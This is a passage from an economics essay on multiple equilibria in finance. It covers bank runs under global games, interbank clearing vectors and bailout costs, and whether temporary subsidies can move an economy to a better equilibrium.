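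The promise has to be credible, though. Diamond and Dybvig warn that if a central bank may refuse to lend, doubts about whether it will can cause a run, and they give the Federal Reserve in the 1930s as an example. They also assume the bank's investments are safe. With risky investments, insurance may encourage banks to gamble, so they expect insurance to require regulation as well.

Their diagnosis seems to have influenced policy. A Cato Institute article about the model reports that the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the paper was published, and attributes some of this rise to the paper.

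### A bank run below a threshold

*Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort* (Rochet and Vives, 2004) applies the theory of global games to bank runs. The lenders in the model are fund managers, who withdraw if they think the bank is too likely to fail. Each sees the value of the bank's assets with a small private error.

Suppose a bank owes 100 to such lenders. It holds 20 in cash and loans that will be worth V when they mature. To raise 1 early, it must give up loans that would later be worth 1.5. If nobody withdraws early, the bank can pay everyone as long as V is at least 80. If everyone withdraws, it has to raise 80 early, which uses up loans worth 120. So if V is between 80 and 120 and everyone knows its value, running and not running are both equilibria.

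Now suppose the lenders see V with a small error and withdraw if the chance of failure is above one half. As in the ten-player investment game, a lender at the cutoff thinks every level of withdrawals is equally likely. A bank at the cutoff can therefore just survive if half its lenders withdraw. Paying those lenders uses up all the cash plus loans worth 45, and paying the other half takes another 50, so the cutoff is 95. A bank with V between 80 and 95 fails although it could have paid everyone in the end.

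On this view, policy works by moving the cutoff. If the central bank lends on terms that let the bank raise 1 in cash by giving up only 1.2 in loans, the cutoff falls to 86, and a bank with V at 90 is safe. If everyone knew V exactly, the run would still be an equilibrium when V is 90, because a full run would use up loans worth 96. A cautious regulator who assumed the least equilibrium would think this support useless, while one who used the threshold would expect it to stop the run. Requiring the bank to hold more cash also helps. With 50 in cash, it could pay half its lenders without selling any loans, and would fail only if insolvent.

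The fact that a policy costs nothing therefore doesn't prove that there were two equilibria. At 90, the central bank's offer also goes unused, because no lender withdraws. But if V is 70, the bank has only 90 to pay debts of 100, and a full guarantee costs the government at least 10. This case can't arise in Diamond and Dybvig's model, because the investments are safe.

The distinction also matters for other remedies. *Bank Runs, Fragility, and Credit Easing* (Amador and Bianchi, 2021) studies central bank asset purchases in a model where either panic or poor fundamentals can cause banks to fail. The purchases can help when panic causes the crisis but may do harm when poor fundamentals do.

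Historical evidence favours a large role for fundamentals. Using records of American banks going back to the 1860s, Correia, Luck and Verner (*Failing Banks*, first circulated in 2024) found that simple measures from public accounts predicted failures well, even before deposit insurance, when runs were common. This counts against the idea that runs strike sound and weak banks alike, but it fits the threshold model, in which a run can still destroy a weak but solvent bank. They also found that so little was recovered from failed banks' assets that most of these banks were probably insolvent even without a run. However, winding up a bank can itself destroy value, which can make a solvent bank look insolvent afterwards.

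### Debts between banks

Banks can also cause each other to fail without a depositor run. Suppose two banks each owe the other 10 and owe their own depositors 4. Each holds 5 in outside assets, and a bank that cannot pay all its debts pays nothing.

| For each bank | The other pays | The other does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assets | 5 | 5 |
| Received from the other bank | 10 | 0 |
| Total debts | 14 | 14 |
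| Result | 1 left over | 9 short |

The same balance sheets are consistent with two outcomes. Both banks can afford to pay if both do, but if neither pays, neither can afford to. Even the depositors then get nothing, although the banks together hold 10 in outside assets and owe depositors only 8.

Economists call a consistent set of payments a clearing vector, a term from Eisenberg and Noe (2001). A bank that receives more can pay at least as much as before, so Tarski's theorem guarantees a greatest and a least clearing vector. The banks in this model pay whatever they can and make no strategic choices. But Jackson and Pernoud (2024) point out in *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks* that the model is equivalent to a game with strategic complementarities in which banks prefer to pay their debts when they can.

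The bad outcome depends on what a failing bank does with its assets. In Eisenberg and Noe's model, a failing bank divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. If each bank in the example starts with only its 5, it pays about 3.57 to the other, so each then has about 8.57 to pay out. After four rounds of such payments, both banks can pay in full, and this is the only consistent outcome.

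Rogers and Veraart (2013) showed that several clearing vectors can exist when default is costly. In the example, joint failure becomes possible once default destroys more than a tenth of a bank's assets. Actual losses may well be that large, since Jackson and Pernoud's 2020 draft cites estimates of 20 to 30 per cent.

### Why studies assume the greatest clearing vector

Most research on financial contagion uses the greatest clearing vector, which has the fewest defaults. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) adopts it wherever there is ambiguity. *Worst-Case Contagion in Financial Networks* (2026) uses it because it leaves the least debt unpaid, and *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) computes it with an algorithm from Rogers and Veraart.

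Choosing the greatest clearing vector makes sense for measuring the damage done by a shock alone, because the remaining defaults would happen however confident banks were, but it is optimistic as a forecast. The choice makes little difference in *Worst-Case Contagion*, where default has no extra cost and the clearing vector is usually unique. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* includes losses on default, so it could underestimate failures if banks stop paying each other even when a better outcome is possible.

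It is also unclear how banks would reach the greatest clearing vector by themselves. If each bank in the example waits for the other's 10 before paying, neither pays. Jackson and Pernoud cite a result by Csóka and Herings that most decentralised ways of clearing debts lead to the least vector. They also cite Fleming and Keane's finding that almost 74 per cent of failures to settle trades in US government bonds in March 2020 were "daisy-chain" failures, which central netting of all trades would have avoided. These were missed deliveries of bonds, not bankruptcies, but they show that avoidable chains of non-payment do occur.

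Netting cancels debts that offset each other. If the two banks cancel their debts of 10, each holds 5 and owes 4, and the bad outcome disappears at no cost. Larger cycles of debt are harder to cancel, because many banks have to show their accounts to a common organiser, and their debts may fall due at different times. Some banks also want to keep their existing relationships.

### What it costs to reach the better outcome

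A regulator can also rescue the two banks by giving 9 to one of them. That bank then has 14 and pays all its debts. The other then has 15, so it pays its debts too, including the 10 it owes the first. The first bank can return the 9 to the regulator and keep 1. A regulator who assumed the greatest clearing vector would have set nothing aside, while one who assumed the least would have had 9 ready and expected to get it back.

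If each bank instead holds only 3 in outside assets, it is 1 short even when the other pays in full, so both fail in every clearing vector. The regulator must give each bank 1 and will not get it back. If the banks still do not pay each other, the regulator must also lend 10 to one of them, which that bank can repay. Jackson and Pernoud prove that, in general, the regulator cannot recover money that covers a bank's shortfall but can, at least in principle, recover the additional money needed to break a cycle of self-fulfilling defaults.

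They also show that, once the holes are filled, breaking the cycles never requires more than half of the banks' total remaining shortfall. The original example reaches this limit, since the two banks are each 9 short, or 18 in total, and the rescue takes 9.

Finding the cheapest rescue is much harder in a large network, because each rescue changes the cost of the next. In one example from the draft, rescuing a bank that is 5 short would save the whole network. It is cheaper to start with another bank that owes it money and is only 3 short, because the original bank then needs just 1 more, for a total of 4. With 20 banks there are more than a billion billion possible orders, and Jackson and Pernoud prove that the general problem is NP-hard. When a bank at the center of the network is linked to many small ones, however, starting with the small ones is always cheaper. Jackson and Pernoud suggest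 that this logic may explain the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG, which some economists see as an indirect rescue of Goldman Sachs and AIG's other creditors.

### Temporary or permanent support

A loan that breaks a cycle of defaults can be temporary because the banks' balance sheets are sound once everyone pays. Whether a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects in other games depends on what selects the equilibrium. Suppose the players in the three-level game have always chosen 0, and the government wants them to choose 2. It can pay each player a subsidy for every level above 0.

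| Subsidy per level | If the starting point decides | If small uncertainty decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players stay at 0 | Players choose 1 |
| 0.6, permanently | Players stay at 0 | Players choose 2 |
| 3.1, for two rounds | Players climb to 2 and stay there | Players choose 2, then return to 1 |

If the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach, the subsidy has to be large enough to make each step worthwhile given the other player's last action. Going from 0 to 1 lowers a player's payoff by 2 when the other is at 0, and going from 1 to 2 lowers it by 3 when the other is at 1. A subsidy of 3.1 is enough to offset either loss, and after two rounds the government can stop paying because 2 is the best reply to 2. By then it has spent 9.3 on each player.

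If small uncertainty decides which equilibrium is played, a subsidy slightly above 0.5 is enough to move the players up from 1, but they go back when it ends. With a subsidy of 0.6, the government pays each player 1.2 per round, so by the eighth round it has spent more than the large temporary subsidy would have cost. A government that is wrong about how the equilibrium is selected either offers a small subsidy that nobody takes up or spends a large sum on an effect that doesn't last.

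Brandts and Cooper's laboratory experiment fits the first view, since workers who had learned to coordinate mostly kept doing so after their bonus was cut. Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In September 2008, after a run on American money market funds, the US Treasury guaranteed investments in the funds that joined its scheme. It ended the guarantee a year later without having paid any claims, and the run did not resume. The guarantee may have restored confidence for good, but financial conditions had also improved by then, so the threshold view would not have predicted a new run either. Investors ran on some of these funds again in March 2020, so the earlier rescue had not removed the danger.

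*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2014) studies a longer-run case, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which brought large federal investments to a poor part of the American South starting in the 1930s. The region's gains in farm employment disappeared after the subsidies ended, while its gains in manufacturing employment kept growing. The manufacturing result is what one would expect if firms benefit from being near other firms and a region's starting point affects where it ends up. But the dams and roads remained after the subsidies ended, so the result doesn't clearly show a move between equilibria.

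However, Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, found that most of the Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War returned to their old place in the size ranking within about 15 years. If the starting point alone decided where people lived, losses this large should have moved many cities to a new equilibrium. Lasting advantages of location may have drawn people back, but people may also have returned because they expected others to.

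History and small uncertainty can both matter in the same economy. In *Coordinating business cycles*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2025) model firms that want to produce more when others do and are slightly unsure of economic conditions. As in a global game, this uncertainty leaves a single equilibrium. But a larger stock of capital makes it easier for firms to coordinate on high production, which leads them to invest in more capital. The economy can therefore settle at either a high or a low level of activity, and a large temporary shock can move it from the high level to the low one for a very long time. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel use this to explain the weak recovery from the recession of 2007–2009. In such an economy, a short burst of optimism would not end the slump, but temporary support could have a lasting effect if it lasted until firms had rebuilt enough capital.
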